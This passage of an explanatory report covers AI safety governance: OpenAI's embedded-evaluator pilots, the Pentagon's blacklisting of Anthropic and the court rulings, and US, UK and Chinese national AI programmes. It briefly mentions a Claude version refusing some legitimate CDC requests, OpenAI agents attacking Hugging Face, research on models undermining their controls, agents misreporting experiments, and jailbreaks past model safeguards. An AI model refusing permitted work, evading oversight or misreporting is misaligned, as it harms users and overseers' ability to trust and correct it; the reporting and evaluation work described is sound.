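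They are less suitable for checking readable reasoning, because a tester needs the original text and OpenAI would not let even METR publish more than a few excerpts. OpenAI would presumably be more reluctant to give the text to Anthropic, which might learn from it how to improve its own models. The companies also failed to agree on a second exchange, which shows that a successful pilot does not guarantee a lasting arrangement.

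Contracts with evaluators therefore seem the most promising of the three for this norm. An evaluator that does not build competing models can read the reasoning without gaining a commercial advantage. An evaluator that works with several companies can also compare them and report whether each keeps its promises. This would supply the independent checks that the 2025 paper lacked.

### What changed afterwards

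The fired researchers had urged OpenAI to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the AI research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on disputes, conflicts of interest, publication and discussions with employees.

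The terms differ between evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Apollo has four months and a team of six. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo may also tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work. Without that information, readers could mistake a narrow investigation for a general finding of safety.

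NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that many safety researchers consider the programme far weaker than Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the programme does not provide employee-level access, but praises the choice of evaluators and points out that OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

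The new rules on employee discussions may spare Korbak's successors some of the uncertainty he describes, but they do not cover work like Balesni's, because the agreements are with evaluators and he was negotiating with other AI companies.

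## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

AI companies also set rules for what customers may do with their models, and the US military has challenged those rules. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and that June it published AI principles that ruled out building weapons.

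The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued the drone work with Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Google dropped its pledge in February 2025. In a blog post about the change, Demis Hassabis and a colleague used the advantage framing, citing global competition and arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

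### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Relations were good at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

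Anthropic let the military use Claude in ways its ordinary customers could not, including for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. But its terms still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human approval.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in all its AI services contracts.

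Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and stop the Pentagon's partners and other government agencies from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president power over private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

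Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon.

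Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the Pentagon's case against the company, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close".

### Two courts, two answers

Nolan reports that the government had previously applied this label only to foreign companies. Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

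| | San Francisco | Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who decided | Judge Rita Lin | Three appeals judges |
| Early ruling | Blocked the government's measures, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |
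| Appeal | Government appealed against the March ruling, then both sides agreed to wait for Washington | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, 13 October |

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. When evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the military had installed it, the Pentagon argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

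The Washington judges deferred much more to the Pentagon. In April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. At the May hearing Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In September the court found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

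That concern has some basis. In 2025 a version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The "black box" argument is weaker, because it applies equally to the models that would replace Claude. In the San Francisco case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model, and relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic.

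Together the rulings let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but they block the government-wide ban and the order to contractors to cut all ties. The administration has been divided. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model. In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

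According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

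### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon holds that elected leaders decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a contractor should not add its own rules. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If every supplier banned different uses, officers would also have to remember which model they could use for what.

Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits. There would be no time for that if a missile were approaching. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank close to Trump, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for the military. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. A critic of the designation writing for Lawfare also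 thought the concerns about Claude's reliability as a military supplier were real, but that Hegseth had gone beyond what the law allowed.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where one mistake could kill people. This is a technical judgement that better models could make out of date, but they would not resolve its objection to mass surveillance. Anthropic argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" might permit things legislators never considered. For example, an agency could combine millions of separate records into a detailed profile of every citizen, which would once have required an impossibly large number of analysts.

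The two sides agreed on more than their public statements suggested. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies", makes military decisions, and he offered several times to help it change suppliers. His position is hard to describe as seizing a veto, especially since Hegseth told him that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. Former heads of the armed services and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so the defence world was not united behind Hegseth.

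If every frontier company refused the same military uses, together they would have something like a veto over them. This coordination would give a few executives power over an elected government, even if their limits were wise. Congress could avoid this by writing limits into law, which would bind all suppliers equally.

### The letter to Google and OpenAI

Employees at rival companies tried to get the suppliers to keep to the same limits without a law requiring it. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", they asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to put aside their differences and refuse the same two uses. The letter soon had more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google employees, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. By 10 March it had close to 900. The organisers, who worked for neither company, checked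 that every signatory was a current employee. About half of the first 450 stayed anonymous, perhaps because they feared for their jobs.

The letter described the Pentagon as "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in" and argued that this pressure works only while each company is unsure where the others stand.

An invented example shows when that would be true. Suppose that a company values the Pentagon's business at 3 and its own limits at 2. If all the companies hold out, the Pentagon accepts their limits and each company gets both, worth 5. A company that gives in gets 3. One that holds out while a rival gives in keeps only its limits, worth 2. If *p* is the probability that all its rivals hold out, a company should hold out when

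5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 3

So *p* must be above one third. If the government also punishes a company that holds out after a rival has given in, reducing its payoff by 4, from 2 to −2, then *p* must be above five sevenths, or about 71 per cent. With three rivals deciding independently, the company would need to be about 89 per cent sure that each one will hold out.

If companies in this position can reassure one another, they can all hold out, as the letter's signatories hoped. But once a company learns that one rival has accepted the Pentagon's terms, *p* is zero and it does better by giving in.

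The Pentagon used the companies against one another. On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that no other supplier had ever raised Anthropic's concerns. Amodei could not easily check this. Three days later Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. He also told CNBC that he did not think the Pentagon should threaten companies with the Defense Production Act.

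However, OpenAI made its own deal despite knowing where Anthropic stood. Amodei had publicly refused the day before, and Altman had said he agreed with the limits. Uncertainty about what other companies would do might still have mattered, but Elon Musk's xAI had agreed earlier that week to provide its models for classified work, so the Pentagon had at least one replacement whatever OpenAI and Google did. Google later signed a Pentagon deal too.

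It is less clear whether OpenAI gave up the two limits. Nolan writes that it seemed to agree to terms that Anthropic had rejected. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safety layer in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though his opinion needs some caution because this competitor had just replaced his company. Only the full contract could settle the question. If it prevents both uses, OpenAI kept the norm and found wording that the Pentagon could accept. If it bans only what the law already bans, OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's main demand.

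The letter also barely covered punishment. Coordination needs a penalty for companies that break a shared norm, but here the government penalised the company that kept to it. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen anyway. Lin thought this was because her March ruling had suspended the measures.

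The employees also had less influence over the deals than they had in 2018. Researchers can put pressure on their employers because they are scarce, but about 900 signatures from two companies is far fewer than the 4,000 the Maven letter drew at Google alone. The companies also had more to lose by refusing, since they could see what had happened to Anthropic. If their executives had refused jointly, they might have faced the sort of competition lawsuit that AI companies now face over slowing down.

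### The court brief

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting their competitor. They included Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. They filed another brief in the Washington case four days later.

The employees warned in their brief that punishing Anthropic would damage American "industrial and scientific competitiveness" in AI. They were defending a safety norm by appealing to national advantage, which was probably sensible in an argument against a defence department. They also said that the measures would discourage open debate among the people who best understand how AI could go catastrophically wrong. Lin cited this point in her August ruling as evidence that the government's actions would deter a reasonable person from speaking out.

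It's hard to say how much the brief affected her decision, because trade associations and civil liberties groups made similar arguments. But the employees showed that researchers at competing companies could still act together while their chief executives were criticising each other. Amodei had called Altman's public statements about the deal "straight up lies", and Altman had responded by indirectly criticising Anthropic.

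### What classification hides

Even if all the companies had kept their limits, they would have struggled to find out whether the Pentagon respected those limits. Anthropic's existed only in a contract. The company could not see the military's prompts to Claude or block a banned use by technical means. The military version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. A military unit could therefore have broken the rules for months without Anthropic knowing. This makes the Pentagon's fear of a veto by a private company look exaggerated, but it also means the two limits depended largely on trust.

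Secrecy also affects information about accidents. The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version of Claude before the military uses it, and compare its answers with people's. These tests may well catch serious faults, but Anthropic does not run or supervise them, so it learns only what the Pentagon decides to tell it.

If a civilian model mistook ambulances for army trucks when there was snow on the ground, customers might complain publicly and other developers could check their own models for the same fault. If a classified model made this mistake, the Pentagon might tell the supplier, but the supplier's staff could not discuss the details with colleagues who lacked clearance, let alone with a rival. Another company's model might have the same weakness because its developers used similar training data, and the military might discover this only when it switched suppliers.

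Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew about the fault could paint its trucks to look like ambulances or wait for snow before moving them. But the Pentagon could remove the place, date and mission from a report and still warn all its AI suppliers that their models might confuse vehicles in snow. Companies already report software flaws to one another in much this way. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement would not be enough on its own, because defence bodies are not part of it.

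Accidents on classified networks would also be harder to investigate independently. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, METR's investigators could read the agents' reasoning and publish some of it. On a classified network, investigators would need security clearances, and the government could stop them from publishing anything.

The dispute may also have made developers more reluctant to ask how the military uses their models. One complaint in Michael's memo was that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, this referred to a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a defence software supplier. The records don't show whether the executive was worried about the law, ethics or simply whether Claude could do the job. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic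 did not object to the operation. To make its model safer, a company needs to ask whether the model worked, but other suppliers may now think they could lose their contracts for asking.

### Leaving defence work to others

People who object to military work can refuse to do it, but someone else may take their place. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Researchers have left Google DeepMind for similar reasons, but neither company cancelled its deal.

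Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems. If Anthropic was right about how often current models fail, excluding it removed a supplier that was willing to warn about the problem but did not solve the problem.

The main argument for safety-minded researchers to stay in defence projects is that someone who knows how a model fails can design better tests, insist that a person checks its targets, or persuade a commander not to use it for a particular task. Many of these decisions are too detailed for a law or a company's terms of use to cover. Anthropic had some of this influence for about two years, when it supplied Claude to the military with its limits in place. By its own account, it received only positive feedback on Claude's performance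 during that time. In January 2026 Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

There is little public evidence on how often such people succeed, because classification hides both the accidents they prevent and the warnings their managers ignore. If they fail, they also have fewer options than engineers at AI companies, who can resign and describe a danger publicly within the limits of a confidentiality agreement. An engineer on a classified project could go to prison for doing that. The Pentagon's inspector general can receive classified complaints, but that office mainly investigates misconduct and waste, and it was not set up to tell one AI developer about a fault in another's model.

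## National programmes in the United States, Britain and China

Some civilian government bodies are responsible for warning AI developers about faults in their models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from several companies and reports its findings to the developers. The United States has a smaller centre that does similar work, but spends far more on the Genesis Mission, which gives scientists AI tools. China funds its own laboratories and has begun to control where AI researchers at private companies may travel.

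| | US Genesis Mission | UK AI Security Institute | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may move | Most researchers stay with their employers, and outsiders need vetting to use the platform | Staff come from companies and universities and can go back | Leading AI staff at some private companies reportedly need approval to travel abroad |
| Who may publish | Research teams, within rules on secrecy, trade secrets and exports | The institute, minus company secrets and dangerous details | Laboratories and companies publish papers and whole models, but draft rules would restrict private transfers abroad |
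| Is AI safety part of the task? | The founding order does not mention it | It is the main task | Some state-backed laboratories work on it |

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), describes "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

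The Genesis Mission leaves most researchers where they already work. It applies AI to many scientific problems and is not a single project to build the strongest model. Comparing it to the Manhattan Project is misleading, because that project moved scientists to secret sites to build one kind of weapon. The mission's director, Darío Gil, called AI and quantum computing "the new scientific instruments of our time" in an interview (Nuwer, 2026, *Darío Gil*).

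The mission's core is a computing platform that links the Energy Department's supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models from companies. Researchers can use it to train models on data from a particular scientific field, or to run AI agents that test hypotheses and plan experiments. The projects in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) include simulating a fusion device, designing enzymes and mapping underground heat. The department applies the term "Super Intelligence" to these tools for specific scientific work, which are far less capable than the systems Ilya Sutskever's company hopes to build. The official goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

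About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). That is roughly 1.3 per cent of what Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent on building AI in 2025. Eleven companies have added $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from fellow chipmaker AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Anthropic and Google also contributed.

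Gil says a shortage of money is holding back the Genesis mission. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, but both chambers refused. A Senate draft would instead allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices.

The Department of Energy chose its first 278 Genesis Mission projects in July 2026 and had 297 by October. Universities lead 168 of the first group, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Companies are much more common as partners and make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions, partly because the department required large teams to include a company. University, company and government researchers can therefore get to know each other without changing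 jobs. The order also provides for fellowships and internships at the national laboratories.

Outside collaborators must pass vetting before they use the platform, and must follow rules on classified information, privacy and exports. The department must also set policies on trade secrets and on who owns discoveries, including those made by AI agents. It must tell the president each year what the mission has published, so the White House expects open papers. But a university team that uses a company's private model on sensitive government data may need permission from both the company and the government before it can publish.

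The order does not call for research into whether AI systems behave safely. The Institute for Law & AI reads it as anticipating research with "complex security and safety considerations", but the order's listed requirements concern classification, supply chains, cybersecurity and the vetting of users. These protect the platform from espionage and theft but do not address AI agents that misreport experiments or work around restrictions. Individual teams may well study such problems, especially since one project aims to let AI run particle accelerators. However, the annual report to the president has no heading for failures or near misses, and adding one would be a simple way to share warnings among more than 300 institutions.

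The laboratories have done useful safety work outside the mission. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, helped Anthropic build a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic could hardly have built it alone, because much of the knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous question is classified. The company reported 96 per cent accuracy in early tests and planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum.

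### The case for and against a single project

A Manhattan Project for AI would put the leading developers' staff and computers under one authority. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on that model so that America would reach AGI first. Others have proposed centralisation for safety. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, suggested in the Financial Times in April 2023 that governments should outlaw building the most powerful systems anywhere except in one highly secure facility. Two months later the British government appointed him to chair the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute.

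The models of racing give this idea some support. If five companies merged, they would no longer have to cut corners to beat one another. One management would decide on each release, so a 5 per cent chance of misjudging a dangerous model would stay at 5 per cent. If five companies decided independently, the chance that at least one would misjudge it would be 23 per cent. Safety researchers could learn from every failed experiment, including those that companies now keep to themselves. The project could also use some of its lead for testing, as long as no outside competitor was close behind.

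But a national project still has foreign rivals, and they may dislike losing to a government more than companies dislike losing to each other. Suppose that the five companies in the race model become two national projects. If each can see the other's capability and skill matters no more than safety (*µ* = 1), the leader's average level of safety is

1 − *e* + *e*²/3

With enmity (*e*) at 0.5, the merger cuts the chance of disaster from 67 per cent to 42 per cent. But if enmity rises to its maximum of 1, the chance returns to about 67 per cent.

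Foreign governments might try to stop a national AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would invite sabotage. Secrecy would not help much. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov suspected a secret bomb project because physicists abroad had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and the disappearance of hundreds of well-known AI researchers would be similarly hard to hide.

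Another objection, made by the research organisation Forethought in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), is that one project would give a few people too much power. Forethought also doubted that centralisation would reliably reduce racing. Employees who thought the project reckless would have no more careful competitor to join, and they could not warn the public if the government classified the work. Outside evaluators would have no second developer to compare it with, and a shared blind spot could affect every decision.

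A purely national project replaces a race between companies with a race between states, so a single project looks most attractive if it includes the main foreign rivals. Countries would need a good deal of trust to set up such a project. The Genesis Mission does not end the race between companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google provide it with tools while they continue to compete.

### Britain's testers

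Britain set up a taskforce with £100 million in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute is part of a government department, but it has offered technical staff up to about £145,000 a year, far more than most civil servants earn. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also came from OpenAI.

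People who have trained models similar to the one being tested have tacit knowledge that a tester needs. If a model fails a hacking task, they are more likely to know whether it cannot hack or whether the tester gave it poor instructions and too little time. A government that relied on written guidance from companies could easily underestimate what their models can do.

Staff also move from the institute to companies, as Korbak and Wang did when they joined OpenAI. Companies that hire such staff learn how outsiders test models, which should improve their own tests. The same knowledge could help a careless company prepare a model to pass outside tests, although there is no public evidence that any company has done this.

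Companies voluntarily give the institute access to their models, often before release. Its researchers ask the models biology and chemistry questions that experts would find difficult, give them hacking tasks, and try to break their safeguards. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that month, it found that the best models could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. It also found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. But its experts needed only 10 minutes to get past one model's biological safeguards, and more than 7 hours for a model released six months later.

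The report mostly describes trends without naming the models. This probably makes companies more willing to provide access, but it also means that customers and rival companies cannot tell whose safeguards took 10 minutes to break. The institute does a lot to meet one of the four requirements for coordination, a common view of the risk, but only partly meets another, because it gives companies limited information about one another. It also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, which anyone can use to repeat a published test under the same conditions. This makes companies' claims easier to check.

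On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. They also created a team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on studying criminal misuse of AI.

The new name seems to have changed the technical work less than critics feared. Five months after the change, six of the institute's researchers co-wrote the paper on readable AI reasoning. That month the institute also started the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, with partners including Canada's safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic. In December 2026 it was still warning that AI systems were becoming harder to monitor. This research would be justified even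 without a threat from criminals or foreign spies, so the institute evidently still studies accidents and loss of control as well as attacks.

Researchers who study bias lost more, because the government institute no longer prioritises studying whether unreleased models treat people unfairly, and few academics have comparable access to those models. The institute's name may also affect which foreign partners feel able to work with it, because governments share security information mainly with their allies.

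### The renamed US centre and the international network

The US AI Safety Institute dates from November 2023. Paul Christiano became its head of AI safety the following spring. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, although the institute's standards had always been voluntary.

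The US centre kept testing models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. It also gained two tasks that Britain's institute does not have: assessing AI systems from rival countries and opposing foreign regulation that burdens American companies. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance.

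The finding is useful to anyone choosing a model, and Chinese developers could use it to improve their safeguards. But those developers have reason to distrust a test when the minister responsible for it uses the results to promote their competitors. A joint test by institutes from several countries would be more persuasive.

The American and British testing bodies continued to cooperate after both were renamed. In 2025 the two examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. The American body found two security flaws that together could let an attacker take control of the agent's computer session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The British body reported more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse.

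Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members run joint tests and compare their methods, which matters because small differences in how two institutes set up the same test can change the score. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". China is not a member. Its nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, links existing universities and laboratories and mainly represents China abroad.

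### China's laboratories and limits on travel

China also has AI laboratories funded by national or local governments, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. These laboratories publish widely. But private companies build China's strongest models, often with people who trained or worked at the laboratories. Yang Zhilin, who founded the AI company Moonshot, had worked on one of the Beijing academy's early large models.

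The government's recent controls mainly concern such private companies. Some of the controls are law, while others are known only from journalists' unnamed sources.

| Date | Control | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Officials advise AI executives not to visit the United States, and DeepSeek staff hand in passports | Press reports |
| May 2026 | Leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need approval to go abroad | Press reports |
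| 1 July 2026 | Investors may not send technical staff abroad as a way round export bans | Regulation in force |
| 15 September 2026 | Officials may stop people leaving China if they have broken export or technology-trade rules | Regulation in force |
| 28 September 2026 | The spouses and children of some executives also need approval | Press report |
| 16 October 2026 | Exporters of 23 AI technologies would face bans or licensing | Draft, with registration already required |

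The reports that top AI researchers need approval to leave China come mainly from Bloomberg, which cited people familiar with the matter. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, and The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* both relay Bloomberg's May account. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds an earlier Wall Street Journal report that officials feared researchers might leak technical secrets, or that the United States might detain executives as bargaining chips. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Bloomberg's sources said in September that the authorities planned to add more people to the list over time.

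The September regulation is public and narrower than what these reports describe. According to Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop Chinese citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on exports or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Unlike the article's other exit bans, which last six months to three years, this one has no fixed length. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless that might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

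Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that nobody can receive such a ban merely because of their job or employer, and add that the regulation creates no new system of permission to leave. If Bloomberg is right that some AI staff need permission before every trip, the requirement must come from something else, such as unpublished instructions or pressure on employers.

The wording still gives officials wide discretion. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026) notes that "may endanger" lets them act before any harm occurs. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether a conversation, or remote access to a computer, could count as a transfer of controlled technology. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says in The New Indian Express's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that only actual cases will show outsiders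 how China uses the power.

Even a rule that officials rarely use could discourage safety discussions. An engineer at DeepSeek who knows how a model behaved during training may be the best person to warn foreign developers about a similar fault. But the engineer would first have to be sure that nothing in the conversation counted as controlled technology. Korbak faced a comparable problem when he spoke to METR, although he risked his job rather than his right to leave the country.

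The July rules came after Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. Meta agreed that December to buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities ordered the parties to undo the deal, and Manus announced in August 2026 that it was independent again. The new rules would make a similar move harder. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* notes that the rules restrict sending technical personnel across borders.

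In the race model, keeping know-how at home could make China's leading companies feel safer from foreign rivals. It would also deny American companies the experience of Chinese researchers, which would slow the race a little if the Americans are behind on some technique. But Bloomberg suggests that ambitious researchers may respond by emigrating early in their careers, before they are important enough to be stopped from leaving. Researchers in the two countries would then have fewer former colleagues in common.

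Since 2020 the United States has also barred entry to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. The Genesis Mission's vetting rules will probably make it hard for Chinese citizens to use its platform.

### The draft export controls

China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 40 technologies on 16 October 2026 and invited comments until 15 November. Twenty-three of them concern AI, according to the state media report *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026). The ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any particular country (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026).

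The draft would ban the export of some technologies and require licences for others. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine South Reviews, sets out the details. The bans cover large models trained on the most sensitive national data and high-performance agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. The core technology of a large model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

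- Training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights).
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Agents have separate thresholds, such as coordinating at least 60 agents at once while meeting targets for speed and consistency.

The controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the size limit, but Rong writes that it ranks in the top ten. It is exempt because DeepSeek has published its weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 exceeds the size limit and is closed, so the exemption does not cover it. Foreign customers could still use either model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The rules apply to transfers of ownership, licences to use the technology abroad, changes of corporate control, and running an unpublished restricted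 model on foreign computers.

The exemption matters a great deal for safety. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, the US centre could test its models without permission, and so can any university with enough computing power. Outsiders can use published weights to check many claims about how a model behaves, though they can't learn everything that happened in training. Attackers can also use the weights to remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the files once they are published.

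The draft may therefore encourage companies to publish dangerous models instead of sharing them privately for testing. A company that finds its new model is unusually good at hacking might want to show it to one foreign evaluator before deciding whether to release it. Installing the unpublished model on the evaluator's computers could require a licence. AsiaOne reported in "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (October 2026) that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. If the final rules keep that difference, publishing the model could involve less paperwork than sharing it with one evaluator. The company could avoid this problem by letting the evaluator use the model remotely, or China could exempt safety tests.

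Exporting some technology that uses AI to find software flaws would also require a licence. This makes sense because attackers could use the technology, but defenders in different countries need it too. The draft's effect on defenders will depend on how quickly officials issue licences.

In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026), the former US trade negotiator Wendy Cutler warns that Washington may soon respond to China's proposed controls with restrictions of its own. Each government can describe its controls as a defence against the other's, much as companies justify weaker precautions by pointing to careless rivals.

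### Official warnings about loss of control

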